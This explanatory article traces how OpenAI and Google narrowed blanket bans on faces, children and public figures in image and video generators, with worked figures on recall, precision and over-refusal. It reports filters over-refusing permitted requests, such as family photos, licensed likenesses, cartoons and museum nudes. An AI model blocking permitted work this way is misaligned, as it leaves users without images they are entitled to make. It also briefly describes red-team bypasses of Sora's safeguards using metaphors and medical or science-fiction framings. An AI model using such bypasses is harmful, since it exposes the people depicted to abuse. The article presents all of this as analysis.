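# How Developers Narrow Blanket Content Bans in Image and Video Generators

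## What is a category ban, and why do developers begin with one?

Image and video generators are AI systems that turn a user's instructions into pictures or clips. OpenAI, Google and other companies have released them to the public since 2022, and each sets rules on what users may make. Many early rules were broad. During the 2022 preview of its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI rejected uploaded photos that contained realistic faces, whether the user wanted to mock a politician or retouch a wedding picture. This was a category ban, a rule that blocks a whole class of content regardless of a request's purpose or effect. Developers have since narrowed several such bans, replacing each with a rule that blocks only part of the class.

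### How a request becomes a picture

The simplest way to get an image is to type a description of it, known as a text prompt. OpenAI's help page *Images in ChatGPT* lists several other ways. A user can upload an existing picture and describe a change, mark the area to alter, fill in a template, or draw a rough sketch on a phone for the system to finish. Video generators accept similar inputs. Sora, which OpenAI closed in April 2026, could start from text, a still image or another video.

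The rules depend a good deal on whether a user describes a person or uploads a photo of one. The prompt "a woman in a garden" produces an invented person, while an uploaded photo usually introduces a likeness, the recognisable appearance or voice of a particular real person. A name in a prompt can do the same if it belongs to a public figure, someone well known enough that the model can depict them from the name alone.

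A mother might upload a birthday party photo of herself, her brother and her six-year-old son in a cluttered kitchen, and ask ChatGPT to replace the kitchen with a garden. This harmless request passes through a series of checks called the safety stack, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* described in September 2026. A system card is a developer's published account of a system's risks, tests and safeguards. The developer writes it and chooses what to include, so the description of the checks below is OpenAI's own.

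In the first check, a language model reads the request before the image model receives anything, and refuses it if it breaks policy. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the main chat model did this itself in March 2025. A request to swap a kitchen for a garden should pass this check.

Prompt blocking, which OpenAI now calls input blocking, comes next. A second model, trained to reason about a prompt's intent and OpenAI's content policies, examines the text and the photo. The system also analyses the two together, because a harmless sentence and a harmless photo can make a harmful pair. For example, "Change the outfit to a bikini" is an ordinary instruction for a picture of a shop mannequin but an alarming one for a picture of a six-year-old. The 2025 system also compared every upload with known child sexual abuse material, using a tool from the child-protection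 organisation Thorn, and OpenAI reported confirmed matches to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

If nothing has stopped the request, the image model draws the family in its garden. The monitoring model then checks the finished picture before the mother sees it, a step called output blocking. This catches content that a check of the prompt would miss. Before Sora's launch, OpenAI had outside testers try to make the system break its rules, a practice called red teaming. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) records that the testers got past some checks by using metaphors, and that medical or science-fiction settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added more. Video scans check only a sample of frames, which for Sora's child-safety classifiers was two per second.

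An image that passes the checks carries two marks of its origin: a metadata label in the industry format C2PA and an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID. OpenAI also monitors use afterward.

### Rules about content and rules about outcomes

Developers can use this machinery to enforce very different rules. Google lets its business customers choose a category ban. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, a reference page for programmers, lists three explicit settings for people in images: allow everyone, allow only adults, or allow no people at all. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a thread on a Google forum about the company's image model, one user showed how such a ban blocks even harmless images of people. A prompt for a dog walking in a sunny park worked, but a prompt for an adult man in a jogging suit walking a dog in a sunny park failed, with an error message that only customers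 on an approved list could generate people.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, include a rule about outcomes. They forbid the use of someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". To apply that rule to a picture, a checker needs to know whether the person exists, whether they agreed, and whether viewers will take the picture for a real photograph. The first two can't be determined from the picture, and the third depends on where the user posts the picture and how they caption it.

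OpenAI made the same point about Sora with the example of a protest scene, which a film-maker can use in a drama and someone else can post as news of a real event. The company concluded that preventing every such misuse was neither practical nor advisable. Filters can also block permitted uses. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a business customer of Google reported that the company's video filter rejected an artist's photos even though the customer held a signed licence from the artist. The filter could recognise a famous face but had no access to the licence.

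OpenAI has used outcome rules since at least October 2022, when its changelog records a move to "an outcomes-based approach" for reviewing apps built by outside programmers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a similar move in safety testing, away from matching images against a list of forbidden types and towards estimating real harm. The test results for Images 2.5 are still grouped by category, however, under headings such as sexual content, hate and violence. Developers mix the two kinds of rule, and checking whether a picture contains a face is still far easier to automate than checking whether it shows someone without consent, in order to deceive.

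### Counting a check's mistakes

Three measures describe how well a check enforces a rule. Suppose a developer forbids edits to photos of real children and uses a classifier (a model that sorts images into classes) to find such photos. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 requests.

| | Classifier flags the photo | Classifier passes the photo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo shows a real child | 95 | 5 | 100 |
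| Photo shows no real child | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the check flags, here 95 of 100, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the class the check is meant to detect, here 95 of 140, or about 68%. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the developer's own rules allow. If the system refuses everything the classifier flags, it over-refuses 45 of the 900 permitted requests, or 5%.

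A classifier typically gives each photo a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a photo counts as showing a child. With a lower threshold, the classifier misses fewer children but blocks more photos of young-looking adults. OpenAI set its 2025 classifier to label doubtful cases as children. In the company's own test, it caught 97% of the photos of children (its recall), and 80% of the photos it flagged did show children (its precision).

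A category ban can score very well on over-refusal even when most of the requests it blocks are harmless, because a refusal counts as an over-refusal only if the request did not break the rule as written. Suppose that only 2 of the 1,000 requests are meant to cause harm, that both involve a child's photo, and that the classifier flags both. The ban then blocks 138 harmless requests along with the 2 harmful ones, but only 45 of the 138 count as over-refusals, since the other 93 did break the rule. If the developer narrows the rule to harmful edits only and the system keeps refusing the same requests, all 138 become over-refusals.

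By the same numbers, a check that looked for harm directly would work better than the ban if it caught both harmful requests and wrongly refused fewer than 138 of the other 998 (about 14%). It is hard to build such a check and to know its error rate before anyone has used the product.

### Why the ban comes first

A face detector needs photos labeled "face" or "no face". Almost anyone can supply those labels, and two people will nearly always agree on them. A detector for deceptive intent needs examples of deception and facts about the people pictured, and a developer has few of either before launch. Red teaming supplies some of this data, but testers can only guess what the public will try. OpenAI launched Sora with restrictions on face uploads and cautious thresholds for minors, and said it would revisit both as it learned how people used the product.

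A ban is also easier to defend. Outsiders can check in an afternoon whether a generator keeps a promise of "no realistic faces," but they could argue over every picture if the promise were "no deceptive faces." Wrongly allowing an image gets more attention than wrongly refusing one. A convincing fake of a real person can harm that person and make the news, while a mother who can't make a picture of her family in a garden just gives up.

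Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that "broad restrictions always feel safest (and easiest!)". Jang thought this instinct was a mistake because it requires small everyday benefits to outweigh hypothetical worst cases, and because nobody sees the pictures that people never got to make. Jang's account of the bias is fair, but it was written to explain a more permissive policy that OpenAI had launched that week, and it gives no figures for harms or refused requests.

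Even a ban that looks simple can have unclear boundaries. Where Google barred uploads showing people from its video tool, Basauri complained in *Blocked images although they contain no human* that the filter had also stopped a cartoon hen, a fountain with a lion statue and a wig. A forum reply explained that in some regions the block extended to human-like features. OpenAI's policy for Sora allowed cartoon children, but in a 2024 test its classifier flagged 323 of 1,050 pictures of fictitious children as real.

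### Six ways to narrow a ban

A developer who wants to block only part of a category has to decide which part to allow, and the birthday photo shows why that choice matters.

Most narrowed rules depend first on whether the picture shows an invented person, a private person, a public figure or a child. ChatGPT's rules of March 2025 allowed users to edit photos of adults but not realistic photos of children. OpenAI designed the classifier to return "child" when a photo showed both, so a mother would have been refused an edit to a photo of herself with her son, but could have made the same edit after cropping him out. Other rules apply to famous people, and these differ between companies. Google Cloud lists a separate "celebrity" filter for photorealistic depictions, which checks both prompts and finished images. Parents and grandparents run into the limits on children quite often. Epstein,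 in *Safety protocols prevent the use of children (my own or AI generated)*, reports being unable to make videos of the family's grandchildren with Google's tools, or to use AI-generated children in advertisements.

Developers also choose which operations a ban covers. Under the same 2025 rules, ChatGPT would draw a realistic child from a text description, subject to its other policies, but would not edit a photo of a child. The reasoning is that an uploaded photo can expose a real child, which is generally not a risk with a description that names no one. Sora's thresholds for sexual content were also stricter for uploaded images than for text. Stricter rules for uploads have a drawback, which a Google customer described in *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard*. Google's image model drew the customer's family scenes without trouble, but its video model, Veo, refused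 to animate them. Veo did produce videos from text alone, but the character looked different in every shot.

Developers can also draw the line by style. OpenAI's policy for Sora was to reject realistic children and accept animated, cartoon or sketched ones in non-sexual scenes. Suppose the mother asks for a watercolour of the party instead of a photograph. A rule about finished images would allow it, but a rule about uploads, such as ChatGPT's in 2025, would not, because she is still starting from a photo of a real child.

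People usually care most about the purpose of an edit, which is also the hardest thing to determine. If the mother asks for her brother in handcuffs outside a police station, the wording gives some warning, and a model that examines the photo and prompt together may stop the edit. But she might want the garden edit for a birthday card, or as false evidence in a custody dispute of where the boy spent the afternoon, and the prompt and photo would be identical in both cases.

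A photo also doesn't show whether the people in it have consented to an edit. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) barred users from editing images of real people without their explicit consent. Under that rule, the mother needs her brother's consent even for the garden. A developer can ask her whether she has it. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could turn photos of family and friends into videos after attesting that the people shown had agreed, with tighter limits when children appeared. The company can check that a user made the attestation, but not that it is true. The attestation gives the company grounds to act against users who lie, though it doesn't prevent them from lying.

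The last dimension is access, which depends on who is asking rather than on what the picture shows. OpenAI at first offered Sora only to adults, and planned to let a subset of them upload images of people while it monitored their use. In ChatGPT, a parent may be able to switch off image creation for a teenager's linked account, so the boy's older sister might be refused an image that her mother would not be. Google has limited access by customer and by region. To generate video of children on Google Cloud, a customer needs both the "allow all" setting and a project on an approved list. A forum reply to matstops, in *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, added that Veo 3 and 3.1 accept only the adults-only setting in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa. Under those limits, a mother in Madrid could not animate the birthday photo with her son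 in it, while an approved customer in Chicago could at least submit it.

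## How was the ban on faces in DALL·E narrowed in 2022 and 2023?

OpenAI had three rules about faces in DALL·E 2. They covered publishing realistic faces that the model had invented, uploading photos of real people, and generating images of famous people by name. The rules changed at different times and not always in the same direction.

| From | Could users share realistic invented faces? | Could users upload photos with realistic faces? | Which public figures were off limits? |
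|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | No | Apparently yes | Prominent politicians |
| 21 June 2022 | Yes | No | All |
| 19 September 2022 | Yes | Yes, with the consent of the people shown | All |

OpenAI tightened the public-figure rule again with DALL·E 3 in October 2023, and reversed it only in 2025.

### The preview and the May figures

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 on 6 April 2022 as a research project closed to the public. In February it had invited 23 outside researchers to red-team the system. One of their main suggestions, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), was to start with trusted users only, and OpenAI did so. About 400 employees, board members, and hand-picked academics and artists had access at first. Kahn's *Move over, Photoshop* (2022) reported on launch day that the company also filtered its training data, ran rule-based filters and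 had people review finished images.

OpenAI also asked testers not to share photorealistic images that included faces. The rule covered only sharing, and the model could still draw faces. In *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, Swimmer963 (2022) describes getting photorealistic faces without asking for them and then being unable to post the pictures. A request for screenshots from a second season of the TV series *Firefly* produced a man who looked almost like its star, Nathan Fillion, but was definitely someone else.

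Swimmer963 guessed that the limits on faces were there to prevent deepfakes of celebrities. OpenAI gave a different reason for the sharing rule. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update* on 18 May, Jang (2022) wrote that the company had asked early users not to share realistic faces while it worked on the biases that DALL·E had inherited from its training data. The update doesn't mention deepfakes.

OpenAI published the first figures on misuse after users had made more than 3 million images. Less than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations of the content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible. The company believed the sharing rule had limited harm effectively, so it kept the rule and began to admit up to 1,000 new users a week.

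Thirty percent of 0.05% is 0.015%, or about 150 confirmed violations per million downloaded or shared images. The true rate was somewhat lower, because OpenAI gave 0.05% as an upper limit.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* turned the same percentages into "about 450 images out of three million", but it used the wrong base. Users had made 3 million images in total, whereas the percentages apply only to images they downloaded or shared, and OpenAI didn't say how many of those there were. DALL·E 2 returned several pictures for each prompt, so people probably downloaded or shared only a few of them. Reviewers would have confirmed about 45 violations if users downloaded or shared one image in ten, and 450 only if they did so with every image.

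Even with the correct denominator, the rate counts only detected violations. The 30% figure measures precision, so about seven in ten flagged images broke no rule. OpenAI published no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell how many violations went unflagged. Flagging also doesn't capture how people later caption or post a picture.

A confirmed violation also doesn't mean that anyone was harmed. OpenAI's policy barred political content along with violent and sexual content, so a mild cartoon of a senator could have counted as a violation. In *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, Grimm (2026) draws on a personal encounter with DALL·E 2's moderation in July 2022, over relatively benign material that mentioned the Pope, and calls the system exhaustively punitive. This is one user's experience, but it illustrates that the number of violations depends partly on how much the policy forbids.

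The May figures are weakest as evidence about faces. OpenAI had screened its first testers, who could lose their accounts for breaking the rules, and had asked them not to share realistic faces, so few of the shared images should have contained one. The figures are decent evidence that a small, screened group mostly followed the rules, but they don't show much about what a larger group would do once it could share faces.

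### June 2022: invented faces in, real faces out

On 21 June OpenAI emailed its testers that they could now share realistic faces of people who didn't exist. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* quotes OpenAI's reason, that two new safety measures would minimise the risk of deceptive content. The forum thread *New DALL-E content sharing policy* reproduces the notice, which said that starting later that day DALL·E would reject uploaded images containing realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of any public figure, including celebrities. Until then it had rejected only likenesses of prominent politicians.

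The notice's wording implies that the upload ban was new in June, although accounts differ. A TechCrunch report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Begins Allowing Users To Edit Faces With DALL-E 2*, says that OpenAI had "initially" disabled face uploads. The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* says that the feature had existed in a beta version before OpenAI removed it, which fits the notice better.

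A realistic face in a DALL·E picture could come from an uploaded photo or a famous name in the prompt, or the model could generate a new one. Tightening the rules on uploads and famous names made it reasonable to relax the rule on sharing realistic faces, because the faces users shared should then belong to no real person.

A real face could get in one other way, if the model reproduced a photo from its training data. OpenAI had tested for such copying by generating images for 50,000 prompts from the training data, as it describes in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022). It found a few hundred near-copies, almost all simple graphics that appeared in the data many times. After OpenAI removed near-duplicates from the data and trained a new model, the same search found none.

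OpenAI published no comparable test of the two new checks and didn't say how often the upload filter missed a face or how often images of celebrities got through. The public-figure rule was also vague. One of the first questions in the forum thread was whether it covered dead people such as Napoleon or Elvis, and another was how it would apply to King Tut or the Mona Lisa.

Invented faces can also deceive people. The Decoder gave the example of a realistic picture of children in a war zone, which can mislead even if the children are not famous or do not exist. OpenAI's general policy against deception probably covered such pictures, but the new checks did nothing to detect them.

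OpenAI lifted the sharing rule about a month before it announced a remedy for bias, the problem it had used in May to justify the rule. It didn't mention bias in the June notice. In July, it announced a technique for making pictures of people more diverse when a prompt such as "firefighter" didn't specify race or gender. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied.

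The two June bans stayed in force when DALL·E entered beta on 20 July and OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waitlist. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) listed both bans among the steps that had prepared the system for this expansion.

### September 2022: real faces return

The ban on uploading faces lasted 90 days. On 19 September OpenAI emailed users to say they could upload and edit photos of people, mainly citing user requests as the reason. In the examples Gizmodo quotes, people missed trying out hairstyles and outfits on themselves and changing the backgrounds of family photos. A reconstructive surgeon said he had been using DALL·E to help patients visualise results, and film-makers wanted to edit scenes with people in them.

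These requests are good evidence that the ban had drawbacks, which the May figures couldn't show because they counted only violations. But the email didn't include the number of users who had written in. The examples also don't show how large the risk of misuse was, because people who want to make fake nudes of a classmate don't send feature requests.

OpenAI cited changes to its safety system as evidence that the risk had fallen. In a passage quoted in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces*, the company said, without giving figures, that it had made its filters "more robust" against sexual, political and violent content, worked to reduce false flags, and developed new techniques for detecting and responding to misuse.

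The error rates matter here because moving a filter's threshold helps one of the first two aims and hurts the other. A better filter can help both, and OpenAI may well have built one, but a reader would need both error rates from before and after the change to know. Outsiders had some reason to doubt it, since TechCrunch noted that customers had complained of overzealous and somewhat inaccurate filters.

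The remaining safeguard was OpenAI's policy, which still barred users from uploading pictures of people who hadn't consented, or pictures they had no rights to. TechCrunch and PetaPixel both said it was unclear how the company would enforce this. The September rule relied on users' honesty unless the person pictured was famous, whereas a face detector alone could enforce the June rule.

Competition may also have played a part. Less restricted rivals such as Stable Diffusion had appeared that summer, and Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, had told Vox that some researchers wanted DALL·E 2 released because others were catching up. But he was talking about the original release, and rivals don't come up in the quoted parts of the September email.

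Days later OpenAI dropped the waitlist. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported that more than 1.5 million users were by then making over 2 million images a day, so they made as many in a day and a half as users had made in total by the May report. OpenAI again described more robust filters without figures, and it gave no new rate of flagged or confirmed violations. If the May rate had held, and users had kept one image in ten, reviewers would have been confirming about 30 violations a day. There is little reason to think it did hold, because the users were different people and could now do things that the first testers could not.

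In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed how image generators had spread non-consensual intimate imagery. They knew of no evidence that anyone had used DALL·E 2 at scale to make such images of particular individuals, although they cite research in which people got some sexual content past its safeguards. They list face-related measures, such as blocking celebrity names, alongside others including filtered training data, user registration and account suspension. OpenAI also kept the model on its own servers, where it could keep changing the safeguards. The lack of known large-scale abuse therefore can't be credited to any single rule about faces, and it is weaker evidence than a measured low rate of abuse would be.

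### DALL·E 3 and public figures

The rules on images of famous people, however, became stricter. OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in October 2023 as part of ChatGPT, where the language model GPT-4 rewrote each user's request into a more detailed prompt for the image model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that a recent increase in AI-generated images of public figures had raised concerns about misinformation, consent and misrepresentation.

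The company also analysed more than 100,000 requests from an alpha trial, in which a small group of testers used an early version. Just under 2.6% of the images, about 3,500, contained public figures. Some testers had named a celebrity, but the early version also drew famous people in response to prompts that named nobody, such as "a famous pop-star". Red teamers found that hints about a person's identity could work as well as the name.

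This was a problem for the main existing safeguard, which removed names while rewriting the prompt. For example, it changed Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii to "a political leader" doing the same, and LeBron James as a jockey to "a professional basketball player as a jockey". The early version sometimes drew the real person anyway, presumably because the rest of the description was specific enough to identify them.

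OpenAI responded with checks at several points. ChatGPT would refuse some requests outright, a longer blocklist would catch more names, and prompt rewriting would continue to remove them. A new classifier would then scan finished images for public figures, the only check that didn't depend on the wording of the request. The rule was also broad. In one example, a prompt asked for an artistic picture of Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit, and rewriting turned Mandela into "a well-respected elderly black politician". Mandela died in 2013, so the safeguard evidently covered at least some dead people. It also applied to a digital painting of LeBron James as much as to a fake photograph.

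OpenAI then ran two tests of 500 prompts each. For the first, GPT-4 wrote prompts that asked for public figures. A classifier picked out the images that contained faces, GPT-4 identified the faces, and people checked its answers. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none from the launch version.

The initial rate of 2.5% is surprisingly low for prompts that asked for famous people directly, especially since the early version could "reliably" draw them, according to the same document. OpenAI probably ran the test with its safeguards switched on, so rewriting had already removed most of the names. If so, the drop to zero measures what the additional checks achieved on the few remaining cases. Zero in 500 also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, because even at a rate of 0.6%, about one in twenty runs of 500 images would contain no famous people.

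The second test was closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took 500 prompts from the alpha trial that it already knew were likely to produce public figures. OpenAI calls these prompts adversarial, but real users wrote them, and their requests for public figures were less explicit than those in GPT-4's prompts. The launch version's results are below, with counts calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Outcome | Share of prompts | Approximate number of 500 |
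|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% | 169 |
| The image component refused | 29.0% | 145 |
| Image with a public figure | 0.7% | 3 or 4 |
| Image without a public figure | 36.5% | 182 or 183 |

The two layers got the failure rate down to 0.7% by refusing 62.8% of the prompts, or 314 of 500. Of the roughly 186 prompts that did produce an image, about 1.9% produced one of a public figure. The second layer still refused 44% of the prompts that ChatGPT, the first layer, let through.

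OpenAI didn't report what the 314 refused prompts would have produced, so we can't tell how many of the refusals were justified. The checks were accurate if most of those prompts would have led to recognisable celebrities, but if many would have led to pictures of nobody in particular, those were over-refusals, and the rule restricted users far more than its wording suggests. OpenAI also didn't publish the early version's results on these 500 prompts, so we can't use the test to measure how much the new checks helped.

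Independent testing found that DALL·E 3 also refused harmless prompts in other categories. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that every generator it tested, including DALL·E 3, blocked any prompt containing the word "nude", even one for an image of museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. DALL·E 3 also blocked a prompt for an image of a victim of sexual abuse. Results from other categories can't show how many of the 314 refusals were mistakes, but they make it harder to assume that few were.

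### What the training filters removed

The bias that OpenAI cited in May 2022 came partly from one of its safeguards. Before training DALL·E 2, the company had tried to remove graphic violence and sexual content from the data so that the model would never learn to generate them. This was also a category ban, but it applied to training images instead of users' requests.

OpenAI first trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of images to remove and images to keep. It then improved the classifiers by having people label images that they were likely to get wrong, and ran them on hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set the threshold to catch nearly all the bad images, even though this caused many false alarms, because it reasoned that a developer can add images to a model's training later but will struggle to remove what the model has already learned. The filters removed about 5%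 of the data, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images didn't violate its policy.

To see what the filters did, the company trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit content, as intended, but also fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy had already drawn more men than women, and the filtered copy drew men almost exclusively.

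OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering and found that the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. The company suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, so that even an accurate filter would remove more images of them, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. Vox described the result as another harm to women, "erasure", caused by a measure meant to protect them.

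For DALL·E 2, OpenAI kept the filters and corrected for the imbalance they caused by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In OpenAI's example, the data is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats then outnumber dogs two to one, and counting every dog picture twice restores the balance.

Real pictures don't fall into two groups, so OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the unfiltered data rather than the filtered data. An image with an estimate of 80% was of a type four times as common before filtering (80% divided by 20%), so it received a weight of 4. With the weights applied, the changes in how often "man" and "woman" appeared shrank to about 1% in either direction. OpenAI cautioned that word counts are only a proxy for bias in the pictures. The weights also couldn't restore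 the harmless images that the filters had removed.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad training-data filters for sexual and violent imagery and added more specific ones for the content that worried it most, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI says this gave the model more training data and reduced its bias against generating women. The system card has no before-and-after figure for that claim. The people in images from the alpha trial were mostly white, young and female, but those images reflect the testers' prompts as well as what the model had learned.

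When training filters are looser, later checks have to catch more. The early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced unrequested suggestive images, most noticeably of women, even from ordinary prompts such as someone enjoying a picnic in the park. OpenAI doesn't say whether the relaxed filters contributed. It built a classifier to check every finished image for suggestive content, and if the classifier found any, the system generated the image again while steering away from that content.

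OpenAI published error rates for both misses and false alarms for this classifier, which it hadn't done for the filters in September 2022. It had trained the first version on images labelled according to their prompts, and many of the labels were wrong because a prompt that looks unsafe can still produce a safe picture. OpenAI cleaned up the labels and pasted small explicit images into harmless ones to train the classifier to detect small offensive areas. It also ran the classifier on three sections of each image instead of only the centre. Recall on images from the alpha trial rose from 73.5% to 93.9%, while on a separate test set the share of harmless images wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. On 64 especially difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, the first version caught one and the final version caught 50.

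## Why did ChatGPT begin to allow images of public figures in 2025?

The DALL·E 3 rule against images of public figures lasted about 17 months. On 25 March 2025 OpenAI began to replace DALL·E in ChatGPT with an image generator built into GPT-4o, one of its main language models. Users could depict adult public figures unless those people objected. OpenAI argued for this change more fully than for any change to the DALL·E 2 rules, but it published no test results for public figures.

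### The old rule in the 2024 election

OpenAI (2024) estimated that, under the old rule, ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the November 2024 US election, or more than 8,000 a day.

The figure shows a lot of demand, though perhaps from fewer people than it suggests, since someone who rewords a refused prompt five times can add six to the count. OpenAI reported it under the heading of preventing deepfakes but didn't say what users had asked for. A prompt for Trump and Harris dancing a tango would have counted the same as one for a forged photo of Biden in hospital. OpenAI also said it had seen no evidence of election-related influence operations going viral with the help of its models, which is reassuring but doesn't show how much the ban contributed.

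### What OpenAI allowed and what it still blocked

Under the new rule, fame alone was no longer a reason to refuse. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4o system card that adult public figures would get the same safeguards as anyone whose photo a user uploads for editing. It would still try to block several kinds of image:

- photorealistic images of public figures under 18
- erotic images, with extra safeguards against sexual deepfakes
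- violent or hateful images that broke its policies
- instructions for illegal activities
- images of public figures who had opted out

The company also mentioned unnamed "other areas". It hoped the change would help with educational, historical, satirical and political speech.

Most of the list concerns what a picture contains, but a picture can deceive people without containing anything on the list. For example, a photorealistic image of a senator accepting an envelope of cash contains no nudity, violence or hate. DALL·E 3 was supposed to block such an image because the senator was famous. Once OpenAI dropped that reason, a checker had to recognise the image as a likely deception. OpenAI had a general rule against misleading people, but a checker can't see the caption that a user will add later. The company attached a metadata label to every image, but BGR's *ChatGPT celebrity deepfakes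 are going viral* (2025) criticised the lack of a visible watermark to warn people who never look at metadata.

OpenAI acknowledged a similar difficulty with bullying. Users might harass someone with a picture that only the victim would understand, and the company relied on people to report such cases.

Reports from the first days don't reliably show how the new rule worked. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, Willison described a gradual rollout in which some users still got pictures from DALL·E, at first with no sign of which system had made them, so a refusal that week could have come from the old rule.

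### Jang's argument

Two days after the launch, OpenAI's Joanne Jang defended the new policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, describing a move from blanket refusals to "a more precise approach focused on preventing real-world harm". Her four main arguments mix value judgements with claims that data could support or undermine.

Jang first argued that AI company employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. This is a value judgement, and OpenAI didn't apply it consistently, since the same launch added a refusal for pictures in the style of living artists. The argument is stronger on the narrower question of who counts as a public figure. OpenAI had to maintain a blocklist of names for DALL·E 3, so somebody had to decide who was famous enough to be on it. Jang wanted the policy to treat people equally "regardless of their 'status'" and to leave the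 choice to the people depicted.

Equal treatment fixes something odd in the older rules. From September 2022, a DALL·E 2 user could edit a photo of a consenting neighbour but couldn't make even a painting of the president. However, equal rules also ignore real differences between the two. A user needs no photo to depict the president, and a fake of the president can mislead far more people, but there are also better reasons to let people mock a president than a neighbour.

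Willison, a software developer, welcomed the point about arbiters in a note on *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. He wrote that when OpenAI was the only company with models worth using, it had felt as though San Francisco's values were being pushed on the whole world, and that the growing number of competitors had since ended that. Competition also makes the old ban matter less, because satirists and forgers alike could use another generator if ChatGPT refused their requests.

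To illustrate the second argument, that worst cases crowd out everyday benefits, Jang wrote that staff often caught themselves asking whether people really needed better memes if the same memes could hurt someone. The answer depends partly on a value judgment about how many good jokes make up for one damaging fake, and partly on the empirical question of how many of each a looser rule would produce, which Jang did not estimate. The 250,000 rejected requests were the closest thing to published evidence of demand, but the post doesn't mention them. Weighing jokes against fakes also obscures the fact that the user gets the joke while the person in the picture, or a stranger who believes it, suffers the harm.

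Jang's third argument was that refusing requests has hidden downsides. Jang quotes a colleague, Jason Kwon, who compared a model that refuses everything to a ship that never leaves harbour. Refusals surely do have downsides, but OpenAI can see them better than Jang suggests, since it had counted the requests it refused for images of five politicians. It could have sampled those requests and reported how many looked like satire, homework or attempted fraud. Some of the harm from a permissive rule is harder for the company to see, because it happens after a picture has left ChatGPT.

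Fourth, OpenAI argued that it had made progress towards "more precise technical levers". There is some reason to believe this purely empirical claim. DALL·E 3 relied heavily on blocking names and rewriting prompts, whereas the new system had a monitor trained to reason about OpenAI's policies and check finished images against them. This monitor could plausibly distinguish a political cartoon from sexual abuse of a politician's likeness.

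OpenAI's published tests don't show how well the new checks separate harmful images of public figures from harmless ones. OpenAI gave scores for the whole safety stack and for categories such as erotic content, but didn't say how many of the test prompts involved public figures. It also compared the new system with DALL·E 3 only on bias, so readers can't tell whether the new checks would have stopped more harmful pictures of politicians, or wrongly refused fewer harmless ones, than the old checks.

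Jang expected critics to say that OpenAI had lowered its standards, and answered by pointing to the team's research, debates and care for users. This answer included no measurements, but the value judgements behind the change could justify much of it without them. For example, one doesn't need a study to think that people should be able to caricature a politician, and the DALL·E 3 rule had covered even a digital painting of LeBron James.

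That case is much weaker for fake photographs. OpenAI could have allowed drawings and paintings of public figures and kept the ban on photorealistic images, which would have served many satirists with less risk of deception. Jang doesn't discuss this option. BGR similarly objected that a picture that looks like a real photo can manipulate public opinion, while nobody mistakes a Studio Ghibli-style picture of Trump for news.

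### Who could use the opt-out?

The opt-out was meant to give public figures a say without banning images of all of them. According to the system card, public figures could opt out, while Jang offered the option to "anyone who can be depicted by our models". These groups may differ slightly, because the model may be able to depict a regional politician or a well-known chemist who doesn't consider themselves a public figure. Such a person would have to ask ChatGPT for a picture of themselves to find out whether it can.

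They would also have to learn that the opt-out existed. OpenAI mentioned it in one sentence of the system card without saying how to use it, and Jang explained it on a personal blog. The day after Jang's post, BGR was still asking where the list was, how people could join it and why OpenAI hadn't announced it before the launch. By July 2025, OpenAI's policy page for images and videos linked to a form.

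Subject to the general safeguards, ChatGPT can still depict people who never hear of the opt-out list. It is also hard to tell why someone hasn't opted out. Two weeks after the launch, UTS (2025), a commentary from an Australian university, observed that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could.

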